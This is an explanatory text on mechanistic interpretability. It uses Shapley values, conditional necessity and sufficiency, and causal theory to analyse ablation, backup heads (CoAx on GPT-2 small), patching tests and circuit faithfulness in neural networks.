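An exact Shapley value requires the score of every subset of components. Each added component doubles the number of subsets, so the calculation is feasible only for very few components. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides a single attention head into three: its queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and its values, which determine what it copies. Three components form only eight subsets, so the paper can write out the formula in full.

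For larger networks, researchers sample random orders, remove the components one by one in each order, and record how far the score falls at each step. Each order takes about n evaluations and yields one marginal effect for every component. The error in a component's average effect shrinks with the square root of the number of orders.

Even one order takes a lot of computation in a large network. Ghorbani and Zou studied Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters (units that each scan the image for one pattern), so a full order would need 17,216 evaluations. They used two shortcuts. They stopped removing filters once the network's performance had fallen below a set level, and counted the remaining marginal effects as zero. They also wanted to find only the 100 most important filters, so they stopped sampling any filter whose estimate was clearly above or below the cutoff for that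 group. Each shortcut made the calculation roughly ten times faster.

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change it. For four image classes, Ghorbani and Zou also compared their ranking with one based on the damage from removing each filter alone. Removing the top filters together did more harm when they were chosen by Shapley value. This test somewhat favours the Shapley value, which averages over joint removals, whereas the damage from removing one filter is not designed to predict the effect of removing several.

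### Lesions in a game-playing network

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested the logic of lesion studies in neuroscience on a network they could inspect completely. The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections and played the arcade game Space Invaders, scoring 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves. They disabled each neuron and each connection one at a time and had the network play thousands of games per lesion. They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings of the components, which required about 70,000 different combinations of lesions.

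In the single-lesion analysis, removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections had little effect on the score, but cutting only the connection from the neuron back to itself lowered the score more than any other lesion. In the Shapley analysis, neuron 0 ranked first among the neurons, and most of its value came from this self-connection. The connection from input neuron −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value, although cutting it alone had little effect.

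Input −4 excites neuron 0, the output for "no action", and the neuron's self-connection inhibits it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 dominates the other outputs and the player freezes, but cutting the input as well restores normal play. The self-connection therefore contributes when the input is present, by preventing the harm the input would otherwise do. The input's marginal effect in the intact network doesn't show this interaction.

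This is good evidence that single ablations can miss a contribution, because Fakhar and Hilgetag confirmed the mechanism by recording the neurons' activity. Neuron 0's top ranking is harder to interpret. Removing it from the intact network did little, so its high value must come from cases where other neurons had already been removed. The network was also tiny and mediocre at the game, in which a human averages about 1,650 points. Fakhar and Hilgetag caution that a Shapley value measures how much an element contributes, not what it computes.

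### Components that lower the score

A negative marginal effect means that the score is higher without the component. The negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small are an example from the IOI task. Ghorbani and Zou looked for such components in a SqueezeNet image classifier they had trained to recognise gender from faces. They scored the model by its accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and skin colour, and removed the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy on the faces of black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, while accuracy on the original data fell only slightly.

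Negative components also occur in a large language model. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated Shapley values for the experts in Mixtral-8x7B. Experts are alternative subnetworks; each of the model's 32 layers has eight, and a router selects among them for each token. The researchers ranked all 256 experts on simple arithmetic, then removed some while the model solved school mathematics problems, on which it normally scored about 65%. Removing the lowest-ranked expert raised accuracy slightly, perhaps because the router sometimes selected that expert when another would have done better.

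However, removing the five lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by an average of 4%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered it by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked expert. A low Shapley value is therefore weak evidence that a component can be removed without harm, particularly when others are removed with it.

Averaging can hide negative effects. When the score is an average over inputs, a component's Shapley value is the average of its values on the separate inputs, by the third condition above. A component that adds 2 points on half of the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half therefore has a value of zero. In small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, Dixit and colleagues found neurons that helped with some digits and harmed the recognition of others.

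Effects can cancel across backgrounds as well. Ghorbani and Zou mention two neurons that improve performance if both are present or both absent and harm it if only one is present. Suppose the score is 1 in the first two cases and 0 otherwise. Adding the first neuron lowers the score by 1 and adding the second raises it by 1, whichever order they are added in. Both neurons therefore have a Shapley value of zero, although each has a non-zero effect in every background. Since a value of zero doesn't rule out a contributory role, a researcher checking for one has to look at the positive and negative effects separately.

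*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) applies a method called CODEC to ResNet-50, an image classifier. CODEC first computes how much each channel (the output of one filter at all positions in the image) contributes to the logit of the model's top class. It does this using gradients, the rates at which the logit changes with each activation, without removing any part of the network. The paper mainly uses a version called Integrated Gradients, which moves the input in ten steps from a baseline image to the real one and adds up how much of the change in the logit passes through each channel. The contributions across a layer sum to the total change in the logit.

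In the five-component network, the score can be written with a + b − a·b in place of max(a, b), since the two are equal when a and b are 0 or 1. If all five components then rise together from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients gives exactly the Shapley values. CODEC also offers a method that takes less computation, multiplying each activation by its gradient in the intact network, and this gives the single damages instead. These equalities may not hold in real networks, but gradients take far less computation than sampling orders. Melander and colleagues needed about four hours on one graphics processor to cover 16 layers and 50,000 images.

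Melander and colleagues found that a single channel can raise the logit at some positions in an image and lower it at others. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, so adding them together obscures much of what these channels do. This correlation weakened in deeper layers. They suggest that early channels encode edges and textures that are strongly correlated across an image, and that contributions of both signs help remove these correlations.

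CODEC's second stage groups channels whose positive contributions occur together into "modes". Melander and colleagues tested these groups by removing channels. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most correlated with the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, groups based on contributions required fewer removals than groups based on activations. These removals are the study's main causal evidence, since a gradient only predicts what an intervention would do.

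The results were weaker for ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images. Removing an entire MLP or attention layer from one of its blocks reduced its performance by only about 10%, because the residual stream carried information from earlier layers past the removed layer. Removing a group of channels within such a layer can hardly do more damage than removing the whole layer.

### Removing filters in groups

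If many components each contribute a little, removing more of them should do more damage. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on a small image classifier with 224 filters and ten classes, such as dogs and deer. For each class, they selected filters that responded more selectively to that class than to any other. They then zeroed these filters and measured accuracy on images of the class that the intact network had classified correctly. As a baseline, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen filters.

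| Filters removed | Additional loss of accuracy compared with random removal |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11.2 points |
| 5 | 25.3 points |
| 8 | 34.7 points |

Removing eight selected filters lowered accuracy by 38.3 points, from 100% to 61.7%, while removing eight random filters lowered it by 3.6 points. "Contributory" describes the selected filters better than "necessary", the word Chouman and colleagues use, because the network still classified most of the images correctly without them.

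The additional loss is 3.7 to 5.1 points per filter across the three group sizes, which suggests that the contribution is spread across a population of filters. These figures are group averages, so they don't give the marginal effect of any single filter. Deer were an exception, with an additional loss of only 4.7 points when eight filters were removed. Chouman and colleagues report that the network had fewer filters selective for deer than for any other class. They don't claim that the results carry over to the largest current models.

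### Backgrounds the network never meets

In normal use, a network runs with all its components. The Shapley value, however, gives equal weight to every size of background, from none of the other components to all of them, so about half of the weight falls on networks missing more than half of their components. Ablated activations may also combine into states that never arose in training. Critics can reasonably doubt that a component's effect in such damaged networks has any bearing on its role in the intact one.

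One reply is that, for substitutes such as a and b, removing one reveals its contribution only in backgrounds where the other is already gone. Chockler and Halpern rely on similar hypothetical changes, but they also discuss a version of their definition that admits only "allowable" settings. In their example, Billy never misses, so a setting in which he throws a rock and fails to hit the bottle would not be allowable.

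A researcher could similarly restrict the backgrounds, for instance to those in which at most one other component is missing. Averaged over these five backgrounds, the marginal effects in the example are 0.6 for a and b, 1.6 for c and d, and 1 for e. The substitutes, a and b, still have values above zero, but they now rank below c and d, and the values add up to 5.4 instead of 6. Restricting the backgrounds therefore means that the values no longer divide the score exactly and that the ranking depends on the restriction.

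The most extreme backgrounds may matter less than their weight suggests. Ghorbani and Zou could stop early because a classifier that has lost many filters is so inaccurate that restoring one barely helps, so most of the measured effect comes from less damaged networks. This depends on the score, and would not hold for networks like the invented one, where a single component can add 3 points even when all the others are missing.

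The objection is also weaker for networks trained with parts missing. Dropout is a training method that switches off random components at each step. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet this way, dropping each filter with a probability of one half. Its Shapley values were closer to zero, and it withstood the loss of its most important filters better than the ordinary version did. Even so, removing the top 30 filters could wipe out its performance, so a small set of filters remained critical.

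## Conditional necessity: what is needed once something else is gone

In the five-component network, removing *a* matters only if *b* is already gone. The score then falls from 6 to 3, which is below the threshold of 4.

This makes a conditionally necessary. Let R be a set of other components and t the threshold. Component i is necessary given the removal of R if

v(N without R) ≥ t and v(N without R and i) < t.

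The first condition is that the behaviour survives the loss of R. If it did not, every remaining component would count as necessary, because the behaviour would be absent whatever else the experimenter removed. When R is empty, the definition reduces to ordinary necessity.

A claim of conditional necessity has to state R, the set of components already removed, because a different R can give the opposite answer. With e removed, also removing c lowers the score from 5 to 3, so c is necessary. If d is removed instead, c is not necessary, because the product c·d is already zero. A necessary component can also become unnecessary when more components are removed. In Fakhar and Hilgetag's game-playing network, neuron 0's self-connection was necessary only while the connection from input −4 was in place.

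### Minimal sufficient sets

A minimal sufficient set is a group of components that produces the behaviour when everything else is removed, but fails to if any member is removed too. At a threshold of 4, the example has four such sets: {a, e} and {b, e}, which score 4, and {a, c, d} and {b, c, d}, which score 5. No component belongs to all four, so the intact network has no necessary component.

Removing a component breaks every set that contains it. Another component is then necessary if it belongs to every remaining set. This rule holds for any network where restoring a component never destroys the behaviour.

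| Removed first | Score | Minimal sufficient sets left | Now necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 6 | {a, e}, {a, c, d} | a |
| e | 5 | {a, c, d}, {b, c, d} | c, d |
| c | 4 | {a, e}, {b, e} | e |
| b and c | 4 | {a, e} | a, e |

Components a and c become necessary for different reasons. The damage from removing a grows from 0 to 3 when b is missing, so the two are substitutes. The damage from removing c is 2 whether or not e is present, so c becomes necessary only because the loss of e has brought the score closer to the threshold.

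The interaction distinguishes the two cases. It is the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages, which equals how much more damage removing one component does when the other is already gone. It is 3 for a and b, 0 for c and e, and −2 for c and d, because neither c nor d does anything without the other.

### Which backgrounds count

In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) describes the same problem in everyday causes, using the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one, and it was not sufficient, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby. Mackie calls it an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Epidemiologists later built their "sufficient cause model" of disease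 on a similar schema, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

All five components in the example are INUS conditions. Component e, for instance, is a necessary part of {a, e}, which is sufficient for the behaviour but is not the only sufficient set.

For the short circuit to have caused this particular fire, Mackie also requires that the rest of its set was present and that no rival sufficient set was. He calls a condition "necessary *post factum*" if it belongs to every minimal sufficient condition that was present on the occasion. The last column of the table uses the same rule, except that Mackie applies it to the sets that were actually present, whereas an experimenter can remove the rivals first. In the intact network all four sets are present, so no component is necessary *post factum*. Similarly, when two bullets go through a man's heart at once, neither is necessary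 *post factum*, and Mackie observes that people hesitate to say that either one caused the death.

Lawyers often have to decide such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), the legal scholar Richard Wright counts a condition as a cause if it was necessary for the sufficiency of some set of existing conditions. Courts have used this NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set) to decide which event caused another. The set may leave out other existing conditions, so each bullet and all five network components pass. If "leaving out" means ablating, a component passes the test when it is conditionally necessary given at least one R.

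However, leaving a condition out of a list can differ from ablating it. Suppose a backup is inactive until another component fails. It contributes nothing in the intact run, so it would not be a cause there under the NESS test, although an ablation could show it to be conditionally necessary. Conditional necessity describes what the behaviour would depend on after a removal, which may differ from what produced the behaviour before it.

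Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual cause (2005) allows still more backgrounds. Such accounts treat causes and effects as values of variables, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* explains, so they apply directly to a network's activations. Halpern and Pearl test a candidate cause under a contingency, which sets some other variables to chosen values that may differ from their actual ones. Changing the candidate under the contingency must remove the effect. When the candidate keeps its actual value, the effect must remain, even if only part of the contingency is applied. For component a, the contingency "b is absent" meets both requirements. In 2015 Halpern proposed a narrower version that can only hold other variables at their actual values.

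| Account | Backgrounds allowed | Is a a cause in the intact network? |
|---|---|---|
| Mackie | the situation as it was | no |
| NESS | any selection from the conditions that existed | yes |
| Halpern and Pearl (2005) | other variables set to chosen values | yes |
| Halpern (2015) | other variables held at their actual values | only jointly with b |

### The objection from free choice

If the background conditions can be chosen freely, almost anything can count as a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Mackie's example of a person's birth, which counts as a cause of their death unless the background already includes their birth. In another example, factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock and workers in London then go home. The hooters and suitable other conditions form a set that is always followed by the Londoners' departure, so the hooters meet Mackie's definition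 of an INUS condition.

Intervening rules out the Manchester hooters as a cause, because silencing them would not keep anyone at work in London. But the experimenter can still choose the background. Suppose ten components each add 1 to a score and the threshold is 4. Each component becomes necessary once any six of the other nine are removed, and there are 84 ways to choose those six. In a larger network of this kind, even a component with a tiny helpful effect would become necessary if an experimenter first brought the score close enough to the threshold. Saying that a component is necessary "in some background" therefore tells us little about it.

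Mackie's own remedy was to include the background in the claim. "A caused P" is short for "A caused P in relation to the field F", where the field is whatever the inquiry holds fixed. Exposure to radiation can explain why a man has skin cancer now when he did not have it before, but not why he has it when other men with the same exposure do not. Mackie accepts that the choice of field is largely arbitrary, but a feature in the field can't also be a candidate cause. Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit with every MLP intact, so the MLPs belonged to the field and the test could not reveal their role.

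Stating R, the set of components already removed, makes a claim of conditional necessity unambiguous, but a small R is more informative than one that leaves the network barely working. It also helps if the experimenter chose R for an independent reason, such as earlier evidence that its members do the same job, rather than searching for an R that gives the desired result.

### Conditional co-ablation

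*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of comparison into a method for finding backups, called CoAx. The analyst supplies a primary set R, such as the three name mover heads of the IOI circuit, and CoAx ranks every other head by how much its effect grows when R is missing.

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record the logits of all the tokens in its vocabulary at the answer position.
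2. Zero one candidate head, u, and measure how far the logits move.
3. Restore u and zero all of R together. The resulting logits become a new reference point.
4. Zero u as well and measure how far the logits move from the new reference point.
5. Subtract the size of the movement in step 2 from the size in step 4. The difference is u's score.

The size of a movement is a weighted variance. If ablation changes the logit of token k by vₖ, and the intact model gave that token the probability pₖ, the size is

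E = Σ pₖ (vₖ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pₖ vₖ,

averaged over the prompts. Tokens that the intact model considered likely count for more, and adding the same amount to every logit counts for nothing, because the softmax ignores it. The method doesn't need to know the right answer.

A head that matters equally in both states scores zero, even if its effect is large. If we measure the size of an effect by the squared change in the score, component a has a CoAx score of 9 − 0 = 9 with b as the primary set. Component c scores 4 − 4 = 0 with e as the primary set, and 0 − 4 = −4 with d. CoAx therefore detects substitutes like a and b, but it would not detect that c is necessary given the removal of e, because that depends on the threshold and not on growth in c's effect.

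Squaring also discards the direction of an effect. A head that becomes more harmful gets a positive score, and one that switches from helping to hurting by the same amount gets zero. A high score is a reason to check how the head affects the right answer, as Gong and colleagues then did.

### Dormant backups and irrelevant components

Their first proposition concerns a perfectly dormant backup, one that has no effect at all until the primary set fails. Consider a network whose score is

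q + (1 − q)·b,

where q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it has gone. The network also has a component n, which does not appear in the formula. Both b and n have an activation of 1.

In the intact network, q is 1, so the score is 1 regardless of b, and removing either b or n changes nothing. The score's gradient with respect to b is 1 − q, which is zero, and its gradient with respect to n is also zero. Any ranking that uses only a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must therefore give b and n the same value. After the primary set is removed, the score equals b, so ablating b lowers it from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

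The proof covers only information about one component at a time, so it doesn't rule out finding b in other ways, for example by reading the network's weights or looking for components that tend to be active together.

### Interactions of every order

The second proposition explains what the comparison measures. Suppose R contains two components, r and s. The change in u's effect when both have gone is

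I(u, r) + I(u, s) + I(u, r, s).

The first two terms are pairwise interactions. The third is what remains of the three components' joint damage after subtracting their separate damages and all their pairwise interactions.

If we add a third substitute, b′, to a and b, the first term of the invented score becomes 3·max(a, b, b′). Removing any two of the three leaves the score unchanged, so every pairwise interaction among them is zero. Removing all three lowers it by 3 points. An experimenter who removed a with b, and then a with b′, would find no effect, but removing a after both b and b′ are gone reveals its full effect.

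The general proof uses the fact that the damage from removing any set of components is the sum of the interactions within all its subsets, where the damage from removing one component counts as a one-component interaction. If we subtract the damage of removing R alone from that of removing R and u together, every term without u cancels, leaving u's own effect and its interactions with every nonempty subset of R. With three primary heads, there are seven such interactions, and CoAx gives their total without measuring each one. Positive and negative interactions may cancel, so the total can hide some of them. The sum describes the change in the logits, but CoAx compares the sizes of changes, so its score equals the size of this sum only for a perfectly dormant component.

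### Name movers and their backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, using the three name movers as the primary set and four samples of 96 IOI prompts each. The intact model's logit difference on these prompts averaged 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of their separate damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

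Removing the backups does 0.30 of damage in the intact model and 1.02 after the name movers are removed. The interaction between the two groups is therefore 0.72, which is strong evidence that they can replace each other to some extent. Removing a random set of eleven heads together did roughly as much damage as expected from removing them separately.

Whether the backups are conditionally necessary still depends on the threshold set for the logit difference. The logit difference was 2.29 without the name movers and 1.27 with the backups removed too, eleven heads in all. Once the name movers are gone, the backups as a group are therefore necessary at any threshold above 1.27 and up to 2.29. They are not necessary at a threshold of 0, and the model still had an accuracy of 71% on the task without any of the eleven heads. A single backup has a much smaller effect than the group. Ablating one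 lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.10 without the name movers.

The eight backup heads account for only part of the recovery. Removing the name movers raised the backups' direct contribution to the logit difference from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads from −0.77 to 0.39, a slightly larger increase.

Gong and colleagues tested how well the ranking separated the eight backups from the other 133 candidates. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

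| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score, intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two states (CoAx) | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from subtracting each head's importance before the removal from its importance after it, because measuring only afterward also picks out heads that were important all along. Applying the same subtraction to the best gradient-based score raised its AUC from 0.665 to 0.938, so the exact ablations contribute little beyond the before-and-after comparison. Interactions beyond pairs also made little difference here. A version that added up only the pairwise interactions reached an AUC of 0.927, although it needed 567 evaluations compared with 283 for CoAx.

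CoAx had an AUC of 0.941, but only four of its eight top-ranked heads were documented backups. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them gave an AUC of 0.984 and placed all eight documented backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues kept the subtraction partly because division becomes unstable when a head's intact effect is close to zero.

Some measurements on the intact model also did well. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers gave 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 0.96. Neither result contradicts the first proposition, because the output ranking compares components with each other and the attention ranking relies on knowing what a name mover attends to. An analyst with such knowledge may be able to find likely backups before ablating anything.

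The original labels favor methods that knock out the name movers, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups that way. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact model, choosing heads that behaved like name movers but contributed little to the answer. Three of the five heads on this list were documented backups. CoAx separated the five from the other heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. Its success is therefore unlikely to depend on how the original labels were made.

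### Do the recovered heads do the repairing?

Heads whose effects grow do not necessarily restore the behaviour. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then froze CoAx's first eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond to the loss. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Freezing the documented backups lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. This is good evidence that CoAx's heads contribute to the repair, but not that they are the best choice, because freezing the heads whose activity varied with that of the name movers reduced the logit difference by 1.97.

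They also used the heads to complete a circuit. A circuit is incomplete if it responds differently from the whole model when both lose the same components. They removed the name movers from the whole model and from a circuit that lacked backups, and measured how much the logit difference fell in each. The two falls differed by 0.47. Adding CoAx's first eight heads to the circuit reduced this gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave a gap of 0.50.

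However, adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup. A small gap therefore does not show that the right heads were added. In the reverse test, Gong and colleagues removed each chosen set along with the name movers and compared the result with removing the documented backups. The logit difference was off by an average of 0.99 for CoAx's heads and 1.24 for random ones, so the match was better than chance but not close. They also report that removing other sets of three heads, matched for the harm this does, does not reveal the backups.

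### Other mechanisms and models

Only GPT-2 small's IOI circuit has documented backups, so tests elsewhere have to use other evidence. Within GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of head in turn (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads), with three prompt templates for each. They froze each remaining head separately to measure its share of the repair, and compared this with its CoAx score. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, so a head's score is a weak guide to its individual share of the repair.

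They then tested eight other models from six families, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-8B. The task, which relies on induction heads, was to predict the second half of a random token sequence that repeats itself. For each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads (the primary set) along with the ten heads that CoAx ranked highest. In every model, this did more damage than removing the primary set with ten random heads. The ratio between the two averaged 6.7 over the families.

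One model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a ratio of 22, and the average without it was 3.55. The best gradient-based score, computed on the intact models, did as well as CoAx, averaging 6.9. Gong and colleagues also compared CoAx's choice with each model's ten next-strongest induction heads, and CoAx's choice did more damage in five of the eight models.

These results show that CoAx can find important heads in other models, but are only weak evidence that those heads are backups. The test measures the total damage after removing both groups, so a head that was already important in the intact model increases the measured damage just as a backup does. Subtracting the damage caused by removing only the chosen heads from the intact model would separate the two.

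### Choosing what to remove first

CoAx needs a primary set to start from, which the analyst must find some other way. The set need not be complete, since the AUC was still 0.94 with only one of the three name movers as the primary set. Including wrong heads reduces the AUC more. Adding one head from outside the circuit to the three name movers lowered it to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

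Given a primary set, scoring the candidates takes little compute. The number of evaluations grows linearly with the number of candidates, and scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

Searching for the primary set by brute force is impractical. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, about 487,000 sets of three and 17 million sets of four, so an analyst can test only a few well-motivated choices of R. If a component's effect doesn't grow when one R is removed, the component is not a backup for that R, but it might still become necessary after some other loss.

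## Conditional sufficiency: what is enough, and given what

In the five-component network, inserting component a when no other component is present gives a score of 3, one point short of the threshold of 4. If e is already present, inserting a raises the score from 1 to 4 and the behaviour appears, so a is sufficient given e.

Let K be a set of other components that are present, and t the threshold. Component i is sufficient given K if

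v(K) < t and v(K with i) ≥ t.

The first condition excludes any K that produces the behaviour by itself, because otherwise even an irrelevant component would count as conditionally sufficient given K. When K is empty, the definition reduces to ordinary sufficiency.

### The same switching point

Conditional necessity compares the same two scores as conditional sufficiency. Let R be the components removed first, and let K be the components that remain after i is removed too. If i is necessary given the removal of R, the behaviour survives at v(N without R), which equals v(K with i), and fails at v(N without R and i), which equals v(K). So i is sufficient given K exactly when it is necessary given the removal of everything outside K except i.

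At a threshold of 4, component a has five backgrounds in which it makes this difference.

| Present (K) | Score with K alone | Score with K and a | Equivalent removal (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1 | 4 | b, c, d |
| c, e | 1 | 4 | b, d |
| d, e | 1 | 4 | b, c |
| c, d | 2 | 5 | b, e |
| c, d, e | 3 | 6 | b |

"Component a is enough if e is present" describes the first row, and "a is needed once b is gone" describes the last. Both descriptions fit all five rows if the sets are changed, so "enough" and "needed" do not distinguish different kinds of component.

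In practice the tests still give different results, for two reasons. First, researchers test necessity by removing a little from an intact run, near the bottom of the table, and sufficiency by starting from a corrupted or emptied run, near the top. Second, the equivalence assumes that i computes its output from whatever input reaches it, whereas an inserted value comes from another run.

### Three tests

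| Test | Starting run | What the researcher changes | What the rest of the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | corrupted prompt, nothing ablated | gives one component its value from a clean run | earlier components keep their corrupted values and later ones recompute |
| Circuit-only run | clean prompt | ablates everything outside the circuit | the circuit's members compute from the inputs that reach them |
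| Adding a direction | ordinary prompt without the behaviour | adds a chosen vector, at a chosen strength, to a layer's activations | earlier components are unaffected and later ones recompute |

Only the circuit-only run measures v(S). It suits a whole circuit better than a single component, because nearly every component fails when it runs alone. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) gave a related reason for exchanging activations between paired sentences instead. Running a circuit alone requires deciding what counts as its complement, which is difficult for a single component.

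Denoising can produce a false positive. Suppose the clean score is a logit difference of 3.5 and the corrupted score is −3.5. A patch that merely damages the model may make the logits of the two names equal, which brings the score to 0. This counts as a recovery of 0.5, although the patch has added no information about the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits of the two names separately.

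### The "Nobel Peace" example

Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to show why noising and denoising find different components. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" (its initial vector) to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer combines this copy with the embedding of "Peace" and raises the logit of "Prize". No other component affects this prediction. The corrupted prompts consist of random English words.

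Noising identifies three components, because corrupting any one of the word embeddings, the head's output or the neuron's output makes the behaviour fail. Denoising identifies only the neuron, which needs both the head's output and the embedding of "Peace". Restoring either one alone leaves the other corrupted. Restoring the neuron's own output works because its clean value was computed from clean inputs.

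The neuron's output is a cross-section of the circuit, a set of connections that every relevant route from the prompt to the answer passes through. If all the connections in a cross-section carry their clean values, everything after them receives the same inputs as in the clean run and produces the same output, whatever happened earlier. The head's output and the embedding of "Peace" together form another cross-section.

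Path patching changes what one component passes to one other component, so the difference can be counted in paths. Restoring two paths, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to bring "Prize" back. The path from the head to the neuron needs no patch because the head recomputes its output from the restored input. If the experimenter instead corrupts everything outside a chosen set of paths, that set must include all three to keep "Prize".

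Successfully denoising the neuron therefore shows that the answer passes through it, but not which components computed the answer. If the neuron ran alone, with the head and the embeddings ablated, it would receive useless inputs and the behaviour would fail.

The head's output and the embedding of "Peace" are both needed, like the inputs of an AND gate. With an OR gate, where either input is enough, denoising finds both inputs and noising finds neither. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, 2025) breaks circuits down into AND, OR and ADDER gates. In the five-component network, c and d form an AND gate, a and b form an OR gate, and e simply adds to the output, so it takes both removals and insertions to find all five components and distinguish the three patterns. Chen likewise combines noising with denoising, and reports that methods with no guarantee of completeness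 omit key mechanisms and give circuits that vary from run to run.

### Two heads that work only together

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, found a clear case of conditional sufficiency in ESM2-8M, a small transformer trained on protein sequences. Most proteins begin with the amino acid methionine, and the model predicts methionine when the first position of a sequence is masked. A search for a minimal circuit led to two attention heads, L1H8 in the first layer and L6H8 in the sixth and last layer.

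| What operates | Sequences with methionine predicted |
|---|---|
| L1H8 alone | 50% |
| L6H8 alone | 5% |
| both heads' separate outputs, added together | 15% |
| both heads, running in the network | 100% |

At any threshold above 50%, neither head is sufficient alone, but each is sufficient given the other. Adding their separate outputs fails because L6H8 needs L1H8's contribution as an input. With that input, L6H8 attends to a marker at the start of the sequence and reads a signal there that favours methionine.

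These heads were enough only because Jedryszek and Crook had ablated components at the masked position and left all other positions intact. When they extended the ablation to every position, the most common minimal circuit consisted of the attention in layer 6 and the MLPs of layers 1, 2 and 4. The MLPs prepare the representation at the start marker, which the earlier experiment had left intact. The model predicted methionine in every sequence when the MLPs were active at both the start marker and the masked position, and in none when they were active at only one of the two.

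Sufficiency also depends on the prompt. In sequences that repeat a single amino acid, the model predicts that amino acid and ranks methionine second. Jedryszek and Crook took L6H8's activations from sequences where the model does predict methionine and inserted them into the model's runs on these repeated sequences. The prediction did not change in any of the repeated sequences, because the repeated context supplied a stronger competing signal.

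### Circuit-only runs and faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit running alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside their circuit and 87% of the logit difference remained, which is a measure of the circuit's faithfulness.

Under the slightly different definition in *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025), a circuit is sufficient if it shows the behaviour when added to a minimal subnetwork whose own behaviour is already understood. This subnetwork is K in the definition above. Most earlier work left K empty, which Chang and Bergen consider a limitation because a test on an empty network cannot show how one circuit builds on another. Observing a circuit inside the full model is no substitute for adding it to K, since the circuit may rely on features that other parts of the model compute.

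A high faithfulness score can come from compensating errors. Suppose a model's helpful components add 10 to a score and its harmful ones subtract 5, so the full model scores 5. A circuit with half of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful components also scores 5, so it appears perfectly faithful although it misses half of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. Comparing the circuit's whole output distribution with the full model's would penalise any departure, but it would also count differences unrelated to the task.

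Faithfulness on one set of inputs does not guarantee it on another. The isolated methionine circuit worked at the first position, predicting methionine even more strongly than the full model did. But at internal positions it predicted methionine 41% of the time, compared with 0% for the full model. The circuit is enough to produce the prediction but not to restrict it to the first position, because isolating the circuit removed the competing circuits that do this.

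### Being able to produce a behaviour

A set of components may be able to produce a behaviour without being what normally produces it. Chang and Bergen found subnetworks that make bigram predictions, meaning that they predict the next token from the current token alone. They froze a model's parameters and trained a mask to keep some and set the rest to zero, so that what remained would imitate bigram statistics. In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings were enough to produce surprisals that had a correlation of 0.959 with those of a bigram model. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the actual next token.

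They then ran the search on networks whose layers had never been trained. For this comparison, they searched without favoring smaller subnetworks.

| Pythia-1B network searched | Correlation with bigram surprisal |
|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.987 |
| random parameters throughout | 0.896 |
| random parameters, trained embeddings | 0.986 |

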